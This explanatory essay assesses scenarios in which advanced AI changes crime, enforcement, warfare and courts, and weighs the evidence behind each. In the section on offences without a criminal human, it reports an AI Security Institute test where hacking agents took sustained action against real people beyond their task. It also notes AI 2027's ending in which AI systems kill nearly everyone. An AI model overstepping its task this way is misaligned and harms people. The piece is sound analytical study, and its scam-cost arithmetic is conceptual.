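# How advanced AI could reshape crime, warfare and justice: scenarios and their evidential basis

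## What the scenarios claim and what each would have to show

Police agencies, military strategists, economists and legal scholars have described futures in which advanced AI changes how people commit crimes, states enforce the law, armies fight and courts decide cases. Advanced AI means general-purpose systems that match or exceed skilled humans on many tasks, including systems more capable than today's. Much of this writing concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little or no human direction. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, contrasts a chatbot that names the best train from Paris to London with an agent that also books the ticket.

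Four composites, one for each field, give an idea of what these writers have in mind.

In one scenario, a few people in a rented flat defraud victims without speaking to any of them. They start several thousand AI agents, which pick targets from leaked customer data, phone them in the cloned voice of a relative and move the money through a series of cryptocurrency accounts.

A city connects its cameras, payment records and phone data to a system that detects nearly every offence. A cyclist who rides through a red light at an empty junction is fined before getting home.

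In one scenario, two states patrol a disputed border with armed drones, and one drone fires. The software on each side classifies the exchange as the start of an attack and returns heavier fire. Within ten minutes, missiles have been launched while the two defence ministers are still trying to set up a secure line.

A tenant disputes a deduction from a deposit. An AI judge reads the papers, puts written questions to both sides and delivers a reasoned judgment the same afternoon, and a human judge sees the case only if somebody appeals.

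### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a course of events presented as possible and worth preparing for, with or without a stated probability. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a date or probability, that somebody can later score. Writers on crime and war mix the two, and so do their critics. Europol, the European Union's police agency, has published scenarios of crime and policing with robots and drones in 2035, and a spokesperson told reporters that the agency is "not predicting the future", according to To Vima. Denis Niezgoda, an executive at Locus Robotics, still treated the scenarios as a forecast. Futurism's *Crimes of the Future* quotes his view that technical and regulatory barriers stand in the way of the more extreme scenarios "becoming a reality by 2035".

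Both may be right. A government that sees only a 5% chance of robot patrols by 2035 may still want rules for them in place, so Niezgoda's doubt weakens a forecast much more than a scenario. Scenarios can also be worded like forecasts. A commentary from Brookings, a think tank in Washington, states that crime, terrorism and militancy "will profoundly change" over the next two decades, but it gives no probabilities and few quantities, so a reader in twenty years would struggle to judge whether it was right.

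### The families of scenario

**Cheaper crime on a larger scale.** Large criminal organisations have needed many workers. Brookings estimates that some illicit trades, including scamming, rely on the labour of tens of thousands of people per locality. It expects a few people with automated scams and faked identities to reach millions of victims, drones to replace many smugglers and hired killers, and groups to earn their money without holding territory. Europol has a related idea, "crime-at-a-distance". According to eucrim's *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems*, the agency dates its emergence to 2022, when organised crime began to use unmanned systems in the air, on the ground and in the water.

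A scenario of this kind has to show what difference AI makes compared with what the same people could do without it. Brookings puts annual profits from online fraud, ransomware and cryptocurrency laundering at hundreds of billions to over a trillion dollars. That figure combines scams that use AI with scams that don't, so it doesn't show AI's share.

**Offences with no criminal human behind them.** Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and returns weeks later to find a working pyramid scheme. The agent has hired freelancers online, who have registered a company and organised its meetings. The user intended no crime, the developer foresaw none, the freelancers may have known nothing, and the law does not treat the agent as a person who could be guilty. Europol went further in a threat assessment covered by SpaceDaily, raising the possibility of "entirely AI-controlled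 criminal networks".

*A Criminology of Machines* (2025) reports that interacting agents have already behaved unlawfully, both in experiments and outside them, in response to sceptics who doubt that agents are autonomous enough for these scenarios. A later case comes from the British government's AI Security Institute, whose *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a hacking test in which agents took sustained action against real people, beyond anything their task called for. The institute had given the agents internet access to copy the tools of a real attacker. The case shows that agents can cause harm nobody ordered, but not that an agent could found a criminal business.

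**Near-total enforcement.** Police forces and tax offices catch only some offenders because they have limited staff and attention. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, argues that AI agents working at superhuman speed and scale could remove that limit and bring about "perfect enforcement", in which the state discovers and punishes even the smallest infractions. Kolt expects the change to be mostly for the worse, because it would crush civil disobedience and people who wanted to challenge a bad law might be punished before a court heard them.

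The scenario requires a state that would use the power to the full, and it is not obvious that one would. *Inside Baseball* (2026) reviews an older legal literature which held that social and economic life depends on some routine rule-breaking. The paper itself studies the automated system that calls balls and strikes in baseball. It found a deliberate gap between the rule and what the machine enforces, even though the rule is clear and exact enforcement might seem the whole point.

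**Faster war, and war with few soldiers.** The border clash above is an example of escalation, in which a conflict becomes more intense or dangerous. It involves autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human choosing each one. The worry is that each side hands decisions to software for fear of being slower than the other, leaving nobody time to find out whether an alarm was false. In a separate scenario, Brookings expects that a small team with coordinated drone swarms could seize and hold territory, in wars between armies as well as in insurgencies and criminal takeovers.

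That depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to stop the attack. The defenders will have drones too. Brookings acknowledges this by describing the contest as part of a centuries-old competition between states and armed groups over new technology.

**Weakened nuclear deterrence.** A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that can survive an enemy's first attack and be used to retaliate. Submarines and mobile launchers serve this purpose because they are hard to find. In the scenario, AI analyses satellite images, sonar and intercepted signals well enough to find them, and a state that fears for its arsenal builds more weapons or prepares to fire them sooner. This would be hard to prove, because an attacker would have to trust the search to find nearly everything while the other side improved its decoys and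 hiding places. Even a few surviving warheads can destroy several cities. A milder version requires only that states fear their weapons could be found, and they can come to fear this on weaker evidence.

**Automated and overloaded courts.** Kolt reports that some US federal judges already use AI to research case law and draft opinions. In the scenario of an AI judge of first instance, AI would also decide the case. Kolt also pictures AI agents as litigants, for instance suing a supplier who failed to deliver data. Agents have no standing to sue, so for now they would need a human to act for them, and online platforms already let agents hire one. If a claim costs almost nothing to write, the number of claims can grow much faster than the number of judges. A court overloaded with machine-written claims would have a strong reason to let machines decide them.

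**Control of force.** Rulers have always needed soldiers and police officers, who sometimes refuse orders. If machines do the work, a small group could take or keep power without winning anyone else's support. Brookings makes a similar observation about criminal and militant groups, which have won political support by giving people jobs. Groups that need fewer workers may lose that support and rely more on coercion. In the opposite scenario, the state loses control of force, either because armed groups can buy what only armies used to have or because the state can no longer control the machines.

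### Three premises in every scenario

All of these scenarios have the same three parts, and the fraud operation in the rented flat shows them well.

The fraud scenario's capability premise is that AI agents will be able to carry out every step themselves: choose a target, keep up a conversation for days without slipping up, imitate a voice, persuade the victim to ignore the bank's warnings and move the money.

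Its adoption premise covers who will use the capability, how widely and how soon. Criminals have to obtain a capable model and get around its safeguards, which Krook counts among the barriers to such crimes. The agents also have to be cheaper or safer than the people now doing the work, and the operators of a scam centre that already employs thousands may be in no hurry to replace them.

The scenario's response premise is its claim about how victims, police, rivals, courts and lawmakers will react. Banks can hold unusual transfers for a day, families can agree on a password, AI companies can close accounts, and a legislature can make banks refund the losses. Each of these reduces the amount stolen without changing what agents can do.

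Suppose a reader thinks the capability premise is 90 per cent likely to be true, wide adoption is 60 per cent likely if the capability exists, and the defences are 50 per cent likely to fail if adoption is wide. The whole scenario then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 27 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show what arguments about AI often miss, which is that proving one premise may add little to the probability of the whole scenario. Here, certainty about the capability would raise the total only to 30 per cent. It could raise it further if it also changed the other two figures, as it might if the capability turned out to be cheap enough for every petty fraudster to afford, but that would be a further claim needing its own evidence.

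The arrest of one gang that used AI agents proves that adoption has begun somewhere, but fraud losses may still fall that year because banks have tightened their checks. A rise in losses proves little about AI capability if gangs have simply hired more people.

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the premises about capability and adoption both held, but they did not determine the legal response. The scheme automatically averaged welfare recipients' incomes and raised debts against them on that basis. Averaging needs no advanced AI, and the government put the scheme into use, but a Royal Commission found the method unlawful, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) recounts. The people affected could not count on such a response. The same work cites the researchers Van Toorn and Carney, who call spaces of this kind "algorithmic grey holes" because they are effectively beyond the reach of legal remedies.

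### What AI agents can do in late 2026

Of the three premises, capability has the most current evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's agents carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities of public models are also getting harder to measure. A common measure is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, defines in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, in an expert's working time, at which evaluators expect an agent to succeed at a given rate, such as half the time. METR's original plot showed that length doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's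 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives its assessment of AI hacking in the title *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The weaknesses are reliability and judgment. OpenAI's agents finish 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and fail 75 per cent of one set of complex coding tasks, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports.

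This uneven profile suits some scenarios better than others. A fraudster who contacts a million people can succeed with an agent that fails most of the time, and can see at once whether the money has arrived. A court could not accept that failure rate, and it has no quick way to check whether a sentence was just. A missile-warning system has to be right on an occasion that may come once in fifty years. The writers also assume different levels of capability. Krook thinks relatively simple agents are enough, because they can hire humans for physical tasks. Kolt's argument is about superintelligence, which Kolt defines as agents that generally outperform humans at cognitive tasks and economically valuable work.

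### Which evidence bears on which premise

Trend lines show how fast AI is improving at measured tasks, and expert panels show which dangers informed people rank highest. Both are mainly evidence about what AI can do, and anything they include about how people and institutions would respond is opinion.

Theory can address what would follow from a scenario's assumptions, but not whether those assumptions are true. Economists can work out what offenders would do if an attack cost a tenth as much, strategists can work out what a government would do if it doubted its second-strike force, and legal scholars can ask who would be responsible under existing doctrine if an AI agent committed a crime.

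Experiments are the best source on AI's marginal effect, because researchers can give AI to one group and withhold it from another. But volunteers in a study have less to lose than real victims and, unlike real offenders, are not being sought by the police. Simulated crises in which language models play the leaders of states show how the models behave in that role, but not how a cabinet advised by such a model would behave.

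Records of how criminals, police forces, courts and armies already use AI are the only direct evidence on adoption and response. They describe systems from a year or two ago, and the records of criminal use cover only offences that somebody noticed and traced to AI. AI governance scholars have assessed many of the scenarios as wholes, and their disagreements help to identify a given scenario's weakest premise.

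## Scenarios built from capability trends and expert panels

Most writers who describe AI in 2030 or 2035 use one of two methods. Some extend a measured trend. Others ask a group of experts to combine uncertainties into scenarios or rank a list of dangers.

### Extending the time horizon

Forecasters often extrapolate METR's time horizon because it expresses AI progress as one number that a layperson can picture. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks and has AI models attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve to each model's results, with the success rate falling as the tasks take people longer. The model's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. This measures how much human labour a model can replace. METR (2026) warns readers not to treat it as the time an AI can work by itself, since models usually finish the tasks much faster than people do.

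In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Growth was slower from 2019 to 2025, at a little less than two doublings a year, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

At the newer rate, the horizon doubles about 3.3 times a year (12 ÷ 3.6), which multiplies it by ten. A 27-hour horizon would grow in a year to roughly 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, compared with about 100 hours at the older rate. A competent programmer would perhaps need seven weeks to build the software for a large fraud, including the fake bank website, the database of victims and the payment system.

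The starting figure could be quite wrong without changing this picture much. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 amounts to about four months of progress, which would make little difference to a scenario set in 2030.

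The shape of the curve matters far more. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes to METR's earlier data, including one that levels off, and found that all four matched it equally well. If the doubling time stays constant, the horizon reaches 125 years of human work between June 2031 and October 2033. If the doublings speed up, it reaches that level between July 2028 and March 2032.

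A shortage of long tasks makes it hard to choose between them. In March, METR (2026) had only about 230 tasks, none of which took a person more than 30 hours. The November update added longer tasks, but Newsroom America describes their human completion times as estimates. Cotra had already noted that METR guesses these times for long tasks more often than it measures them. That helps explain why METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

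Even a perfectly measured horizon of 270 hours would leave a lot out, including what a 50 per cent success rate means in practice. If an agent has an even chance of getting past a bank's identity check and can retry without penalty, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97 per cent. If an army gives a similar agent a plan with five steps, each with an even chance of working, the chance that all five work is 0.5⁵, or 3 per cent.

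The fraudster's figure is too high if the agent keeps failing for the same reason. A model can succeed at half the tasks of a given length because it nearly always completes some and never completes the others, in which case retrying the others doesn't help. A spammer avoids this problem by moving on to another victim.

Users who need a success rate above 50 per cent have to look at shorter tasks, where the measurements are less reliable. METR also publishes horizons at 80 per cent success, but according to the reanalysis of the four curves, these are roughly ten times too long because they do not account for how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty.

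The tasks are also narrow. METR's suite draws on datasets meant to capture research and software engineering skills (METR 2026), and at the start of 2026 it had no tasks that involved a back-and-forth with a person. Yet the fraud scenario depends on agents that can keep a suspicious victim on the phone. Newsroom America gives a reason to expect uneven progress. Developers train models by trial and error on problems that a computer can mark, which works well for code and mathematics but badly where success is vague or slow to appear. On that basis, AI could improve quickly at fraud, where a payment clearly shows success, and slowly at missile warning.

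### From trend lines to weapons and state power

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-writers, tells a story of rapid progress of this kind. A fictional American company trains agents to do AI research, the agents speed up the development of their successors, and before the end of 2027 the company has systems far beyond human ability. China steals one of the models, and officials in Washington begin to ask whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence and whether a lead of a few months would leave an enemy defenceless against hacking. In one ending, the race continues and the AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and rebuilds its systems more safely, and a small committee ends up controlling them.

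A capability trend supports the early part of this scenario, up to the automation of research. The later parts also assume that Chinese spies can access the model, that armed forces can put it to use within months, and that each government would rather accept the risks of a poorly understood system than let the other get ahead. These assumptions rest on judgments about states, and a longer time horizon is not evidence for them.

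Lifland, Kokotajlo and their co-authors have since moved their dates earlier. After METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up research as much as AI 2027 had projected for five months later. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which roughly means that a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human researchers in the world without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Critics dispute the curves behind such dates. Naam (2026), for example, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI does far worse on real work inside AI companies.

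The 2027 forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, which is reasonable when forecasting capability. But the two endings of AI 2027 differ in whether a slowdown happens, so an earlier date for superhuman research doesn't make either ending more likely unless it changes what companies and governments do. An earlier date could frighten governments into agreeing to a pause, or convince each of them that it has no time for one.

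In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that Fortune (2026) called a 20,000-word warning. Its scenarios for weapons and surveillance start from the observation that AI gets predictably better as developers add computing power and training tasks (Amodei, 2026). Amodei infers from this that "powerful AI" could be as little as one or two years away. The term means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work for days or weeks without supervision and can run as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei adds that it could arrive considerably later and that nothing in the essay is meant "to communicate certainty or even likelihood".

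According to The Decoder, Amodei then lists four tools that autocracies could use to oppress their citizens: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance by AI, personalised propaganda that continues for years, and AI that advises rulers on strategy.

The capacity for mass surveillance follows fairly directly from the definition of powerful AI. At the low end of Amodei's figures, a million copies working at ten times human speed could read as much as ten million people, or the equivalent of one reader for every eight residents in a country of 80 million. The copies would work without sleep and would not warn the people they monitored. The state would still need access to the messages and a way to act on what it found, but it would no longer face the shortage of staff that limited older secret police forces.

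The argument for weapon swarms needs more evidence than the trend in AI capability. By Amodei's definition, powerful AI has no body, and the response time of the physical world may limit it. A government that wanted a million armed drones would need factories, motors, batteries and explosives, and its rivals would have time to notice. Better AI could help design and run the factories, but how quickly depends on industry, and that trend is weak evidence of how fast industry can move.

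Amodei's concern about autonomous weapons in the essay is mostly political. He worries about too few "fingers on the button", as The Decoder reports, meaning that a handful of people could order violence that once required many to cooperate. He wants democracies to use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them resemble their autocratic adversaries. Critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. A commercial interest is a reason to check each step of the argument rather than rely on Amodei's authority, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

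### Scenarios built from combinations of uncertainties

Planners who don't trust a single trend can describe several possible futures and prepare for all of them. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, did this in July 2025 in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), using expert consultation and morphological analysis. An analyst using this technique typically lists the most important uncertainties, defines a few possible settings for each, discards combinations that contradict themselves and turns some of the rest into stories. Five uncertainties with three settings each would give 243 combinations (3⁵), so the choice of which few to write up strongly affects the result.

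Özcan and colleagues settled on five scenarios, ranging from a plateau in capability to a rapid takeoff by AI that improves itself. They arrange them along two axes, the speed of progress and how far a few developers dominate the field. In The Plateau, developers run out of good training data, agents lose track of long tasks, businesses adopt AI slowly and investors lose patience. In Big AI, agents become highly capable but still need human oversight, and access to computing power decides who leads. Lawmakers and investors turn against freely downloadable models. A few American companies dominate the market, and in one of the scenario's endings even governments can't challenge them.

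Each scenario has more than one ending. The Plateau has two, A Bright Winter and Decentralised Mayhem, and cybercrime rises in both. In A Bright Winter, an enormous training run disappoints, AI shares crash, and large companies and essential services protect themselves with their own AI. In Decentralised Mayhem, the same run succeeds, and a rival company then publishes a comparable model that anyone can download, with safeguards against tampering. By December 2027 a research collective has broken the safeguards, and hackers are soon using uncensored copies against retailers, logistics networks and local governments. The United States, the European Union and China ban the open publication of very large models, but the copies already online can't be recalled, and small businesses end up paying AI companies for protection.

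Capability, adoption and response all differ between these two endings, so comparing them can't show which of the three causes the damage. In Decentralised Mayhem, the company that published the model urges the whole world to upgrade its cybersecurity, but few people listen. A better test would be to rewrite the scenario so that most small businesses install the upgrades and everything else stays the same. This would show how much of the damage the scenario attributes to the model and how much to the failure to upgrade.

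In The Plateau, progress flattens out by late 2026, but METR measured a doubling time of 3.6 months at that point, so the scenario's opening doesn't match what happened. The chain of events in Decentralised Mayhem could start just as well from faster progress, because it requires only a capable model, a public release and weak defences.

Britain's Government Office for Science used a similar approach in its AI 2030 scenarios, first set out in 2023. It varied how capable AI becomes, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. The five resulting scenarios differ widely in how capable AI is. In one, the technology disappoints. In another, anyone can download highly capable but unpredictable models for free, and both misuse and accidents cause serious harm. Crime is most prominent in the scenario titled AI "Wild West", which assumes that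 many actors, including authoritarian states, have moderately capable systems and that the supply of tools built for malicious use is growing.

The Wild West and Decentralised Mayhem both link crime to widely available AI, and neither requires that AI to be superhuman. Both teams wrote this link into their stories, so their agreement shows that informed people find it plausible but doesn't confirm it. Only data on actual criminals can show whether they do more damage with a free model than with a cheap subscription.

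### Ranking future crimes at University College London

In February 2019, 31 delegates attended a two-day residential workshop on AI and future crime, which researchers organised with the Dawes Centre for Future Crime at University College London (UCL). Fourteen delegates came from universities, seven from companies and ten from the public sector, including the Home Office and the National Crime Agency. The organisers had collected possible crimes from research papers, news reports and fiction, and delegates could add their own. Delegates considered crimes that might occur within the next 15 years. They could include acts that were not yet illegal, because the organisers assumed the law could adapt.

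Delegates worked in groups of four to six and rated every crime on four dimensions. Harm meant damage to victims or society. Profit meant achieving the criminal's aim, which could be money, terror or ruining someone's reputation. Achievability covered whether the technology was ready and available and how hard it would be to use. The organisers called the last dimension "defeatability", although a high rating meant that a crime would be difficult to prevent, detect or make unprofitable. Groups rated each dimension separately, so a crime could rate high for harm even if nobody could yet commit it.

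Delegates rated the crimes using a simplified form of q-sorting, in which people rank items by placing them on a fixed grid. The grid had 16 spaces, arranged in seven columns of 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Delegates put each crime on a sticky note and moved the notes around until the group agreed. Because most of the spaces are in the middle, people spend their time picking out the extreme cases and don't have to argue over whether the eighth crime is worse than the ninth. The symmetrical shape also makes each group place as many crimes on the low side as on the high side, however dangerous the crimes are overall.

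The organisers, who published the results in 2020, gave the columns values from −3 to +3, merged crimes that were nearly the same and averaged the groups' ratings. That left 18 crimes. They rescaled each dimension to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and combined the four ratings into a score:

score = min(achievability + difficulty of defeat, harm + profit)

The left sum represents how likely a crime is to succeed, and the right sum represents how bad it would be. A crime's score is the smaller of the two. Two invented crimes illustrate the effect of this rule.

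| Invented crime | Achievability + difficulty of defeat | Harm + profit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned-voice calls to shop managers | 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8 | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Sabotage of a regional power grid | −0.3 + 0.8 = 0.5 | 2.0 + 0.9 = 2.9 | 0.5 |

The phone fraud's higher rank doesn't mean it would do more harm on average. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage. If the phone fraud had a 90 per cent chance of costing £1 million, its expected cost would be £0.9 million. If the grid attack had a 5 per cent chance of costing £2 billion, its expected cost would be £100 million, over a hundred times as much. The score can't reflect this difference because extra harm doesn't change it once the sum on the left is the smaller one. The grid attack would still score 0.5 if it were ten times as destructive.

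Multiplying the two sums wouldn't have solved the problem. The ratings are relative and about half are below zero. Two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, so a crime that was both difficult and harmless could have ranked near the top. Taking the minimum is a sensible way to find crimes that score fairly high on both sums, and the organisers described the weighting as only broadly indicative.

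The delegates rated six crimes as being of high concern, with impersonation first. Their ratings show that the six ranked highly for different reasons.

| Crime | What raised its rating | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Audio and video impersonation | High on all four dimensions | Profit slightly lower than the rest, since individuals are easier to fool than institutions |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | Very achievable and harmful | Barriers and traffic restrictions already stop vehicles with drivers |
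| Tailored phishing | Profitable, achievable and hard to stop | Harm only just above average |
| Disruption of AI-controlled systems | Harmful, profitable and hard to stop | Attackers often need inside knowledge or access |
| Large-scale blackmail | Profitable, and victims are reluctant to come forward | Needs a lot of data and several AI techniques at once |
| AI-written fake news | Above average for harm, achievability and difficulty of defeat | Hard to make money from |

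The delegates worried least about forged art and music. The bottom group also included fake reviews, AI-assisted stalking, and small robots that enter houses through letterboxes or cat flaps to steal keys. The organisers stressed that stalking is extremely damaging. It ranked low because a stalker usually targets one person, and the delegates tended to give more weight to crimes that could reach thousands.

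The ranking is a good record of what 31 informed people, most based in Britain, feared in early 2019. The workshop briefing described artificial general intelligence, a single system that can do many kinds of task, as a distant prospect. Delegates therefore rated achievability with narrower tools in mind, and put cyberattacks that use machine learning only in the middle group, a placement that now looks low.

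News may also have affected the ratings. During the workshop, a story broke about a text generator whose makers thought it might be too dangerous to release, and the organisers cite it in support of the high achievability of fake news. A panel that met a month earlier might have placed fake news lower, but we can't know because the organisers had too few data to analyse the differences between their six groups in detail, and nobody repeated the exercise.

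### Europol's robots in 2035

Most of the crimes on the UCL list happen on computers and phones, whereas Europol's *The Unmanned Future(s)*, published in December 2025, deals with drones, driverless vehicles and robots. It describes a 2035 in which robots are common in homes, hospitals and workplaces. In this scenario, hackers take over care robots and put patients at risk. People who have lost their jobs to automation turn to cybercrime, vandalism and theft, often targeting robots. When a driverless car crashes, police have to find out whether it malfunctioned or somebody attacked it, and they face a similar question when a humanoid robot hurts someone.

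Extending METR's trend could not have produced this picture. The horizon measures work at a computer, and a robot also needs hands, batteries and a price that a hospital can afford. Even for computer work, extending the trend to 2035 gives a meaningless result. Nine years at 3.6 months per doubling is 30 doublings, which would multiply a 27-hour horizon by about a billion, reaching tasks that take a person three million years. The trend can still be usable for forecasting next year, but planners looking as far ahead as 2035 have little to rely on besides judgment.

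The technical and regulatory barriers cited by Denis Niezgoda of Locus Robotics affect two separate premises. Technical barriers count against the capability premise, because a robot that can't reliably lift a patient has little use for either a hospital or a hacker. Regulation mainly affects adoption. A hospital may have to wait years for permission to use a robot that already works, and the rules may require security features that make the robot harder to hijack. Both barriers could also hold back some machines and not others. Criminals already fly drones without asking a regulator, so the drone scenarios depend less on permission than the hospital scenarios do.

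Europol has replied that it is not predicting the future, so nothing that happens in 2035 could prove its scenarios wrong. They are still useful for planning, but they can't serve as evidence that robot crime is likely. To get such evidence, somebody would have to turn parts of them into forecasts, for instance by estimating the probability that police in at least three European countries will have recorded an attack on a care robot by 2030.

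### Updating an old ranking with a new trend

Updating the 2019 ranking with the UCL method would not show most of the progress in AI since then, because the method rates crimes only relative to one another. If new models had made all 18 crimes easier by the same amount, delegates in a repeat workshop would still fill the same bell-shaped grid, and the organisers would again rescale achievability to an average of zero. Every rating would be the same as before, even if there were ten times as much crime.

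The order would change only if AI had helped some crimes more than others. METR's horizon does not show this because it pools results from many software and research tasks into one figure. The analyst would need measurements for each crime, such as how often a cloned voice fools a relative or how many people answer a tailored phishing message. Even then, none of the four dimensions measures how many criminals would switch to the new method. That depends on what they earn from the old one, what the switch would cost them and how likely they think they are to get caught.

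## Economic theory of crime and enforcement

Economists' standard model for working out whether a criminal would switch to a new method comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay first published in 1968. In the model, people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. Criminals have the same basic motives as everybody else but face different costs and benefits.

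For an offender who cares only about the average result, an offence pays when

success rate × takings > cost + chance of conviction × severity of punishment

Becker expresses every amount in money. He converts a prison sentence by adding the prisoner's lost earnings to the value the prisoner places on lost freedom.

A 1 per cent chance of a £10,000 fine and a 10 per cent chance of a £1,000 fine both cost an offender £100 on average. Becker shows that people who enjoy risk are deterred more by the smaller, more likely fine, while people who dislike risk are deterred more by the larger one. In early estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States, the chance of conviction usually had a stronger effect than the severity of punishment, which in this model means that offenders enjoy risk. Impatience could also explain this, because most of a long sentence lies years away.

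### A scam message at £5 and at 5 pence

Suppose a fraudster spends £5 worth of time researching each victim and writing the message by hand. Two per cent of the messages succeed, and each success brings in £200. (These figures are illustrative, not measured.) The average message brings in £4, which is £1 less than it costs, so it isn't worth sending. If AI cuts the cost to 5 pence, the same message makes a profit of £3.95. The break-even success rate falls from 2.5 per cent to 0.025 per cent, or one message in 4,000.

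The £5 cost of a personalised message used to protect most people. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost. Bulk spam fits this definition, but personalised messages did not when somebody had to look up facts about each recipient. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* concludes that criminals who put effort into each victim had to choose unusually valuable targets and ignore nearly everyone else. At 5 pence a message, they no longer have to be so selective.

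Cheaper messages also make it easier to find victims. Suppose one person in 10,000 would fall for the scam. By Herley's formula, a fraudster who needs one success in 40 must find a visible trait that is 250 times as common among likely victims as among other people. If cheaper messages mean the fraudster needs only one success in 4,000, the trait has to be only 2.5 times as common, and age alone might be enough.

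Automation can also weaken the deterrent effect of punishment. If a conviction costs a fraudster the equivalent of £50,000 and comes once every 10,000 messages, it adds £5 to the cost of each message. If automation lets the fraudster send a million messages per conviction, the same penalty adds only 5 pence. The real difference is probably smaller, since a bigger campaign produces more complaints and more evidence.

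Victims and email providers will also react. The table adds their defences to the example and leaves punishment out.

| Situation | Takings per message | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | £4.00 | £5.00 | −£1.00 |
| Written by AI | £4.00 | £0.05 | £3.95 |
| AI, and filters stop 90 per cent | £0.40 | £0.05 | £0.35 |
| AI, filters stop 90 per cent, and victims fall for the rest a tenth as often | £0.04 | £0.05 | −£0.01 |

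Filters alone would have to stop more than 98.75 per cent of messages to make the scam unprofitable. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) gives the general condition that attacks become unprofitable once the share blocked exceeds 1 − cost ÷ benefit, which here is 1 − 0.05 ÷ 4. A filter that strict would probably also stop many genuine messages. With warier victims, a 90 per cent filter is enough, but the scammer loses only a penny per message on average, so the scam would be profitable again if the cost of a message fell to half a penny.

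Some of a fraudster's costs have little to do with writing, and Herley stresses that the total must include the cost of turning access into money. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves recruit "money mules", who receive the stolen money and send it on by an irreversible route. Each mule is useful only once or twice. If mules took £150 of every £200, the profit on an AI message would drop from £3.95 to 95 pence, even if no filter blocked any messages. A bank that makes mules harder to recruit therefore reduces fraud even if AI writes perfect messages.

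Defenders can also waste the fraudster's time. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) models AI agents that pose as victims and try to draw information out of scammers. In the deployment data behind the model, scammers disclosed information in about 32 per cent of mature conversations, after 10.3 turns on average. In the model, the disclosure rate falls as scammers get better at spotting the bots. The tactic should also waste much less of a scammer's time once scammers automate their side of the conversation.

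Competition among scammers reduces their profits further. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) compares phishing, the theft of passwords through fake messages and websites, to overfishing. Anyone can start phishing, but victims have a limited amount of money to lose. New scammers keep joining until the average return is no better than they could get elsewhere. In the example, that happens when a message brings in only 5 pence. By then, the public is receiving an enormous number of scam messages, even though no scammer is getting rich.

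Herley and Florêncio also predict that easier phishing reduces the total amount stolen, because the extra effort depletes the pool and makes victims more careful. This holds only if fraudsters are already putting in so much effort that adding more reduces the total they steal. That may have been true of bulk phishing in 2008, but it can't be true of the tailored scam in the example, which nobody was sending because it would have lost money. Cheap AI would at first raise victims' losses from that scam, and any fall would come later.

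### When attackers and defenders both get better tools

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when both sides of a conflict invest more. In its models of hacking and of ground invasion, growth in investment first helps the attacker and later the defender.

In the hacking model, a program contains N flaws that its makers don't know about. An attacker and a defender search for them independently, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to be left with

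A × (N − D) ÷ N

If a program has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find 10, the attacker has nine that still work, because the two sides have rarely found the same one. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. Beyond that the number falls, to nine when each finds 90 and to zero when the defender finds them all.

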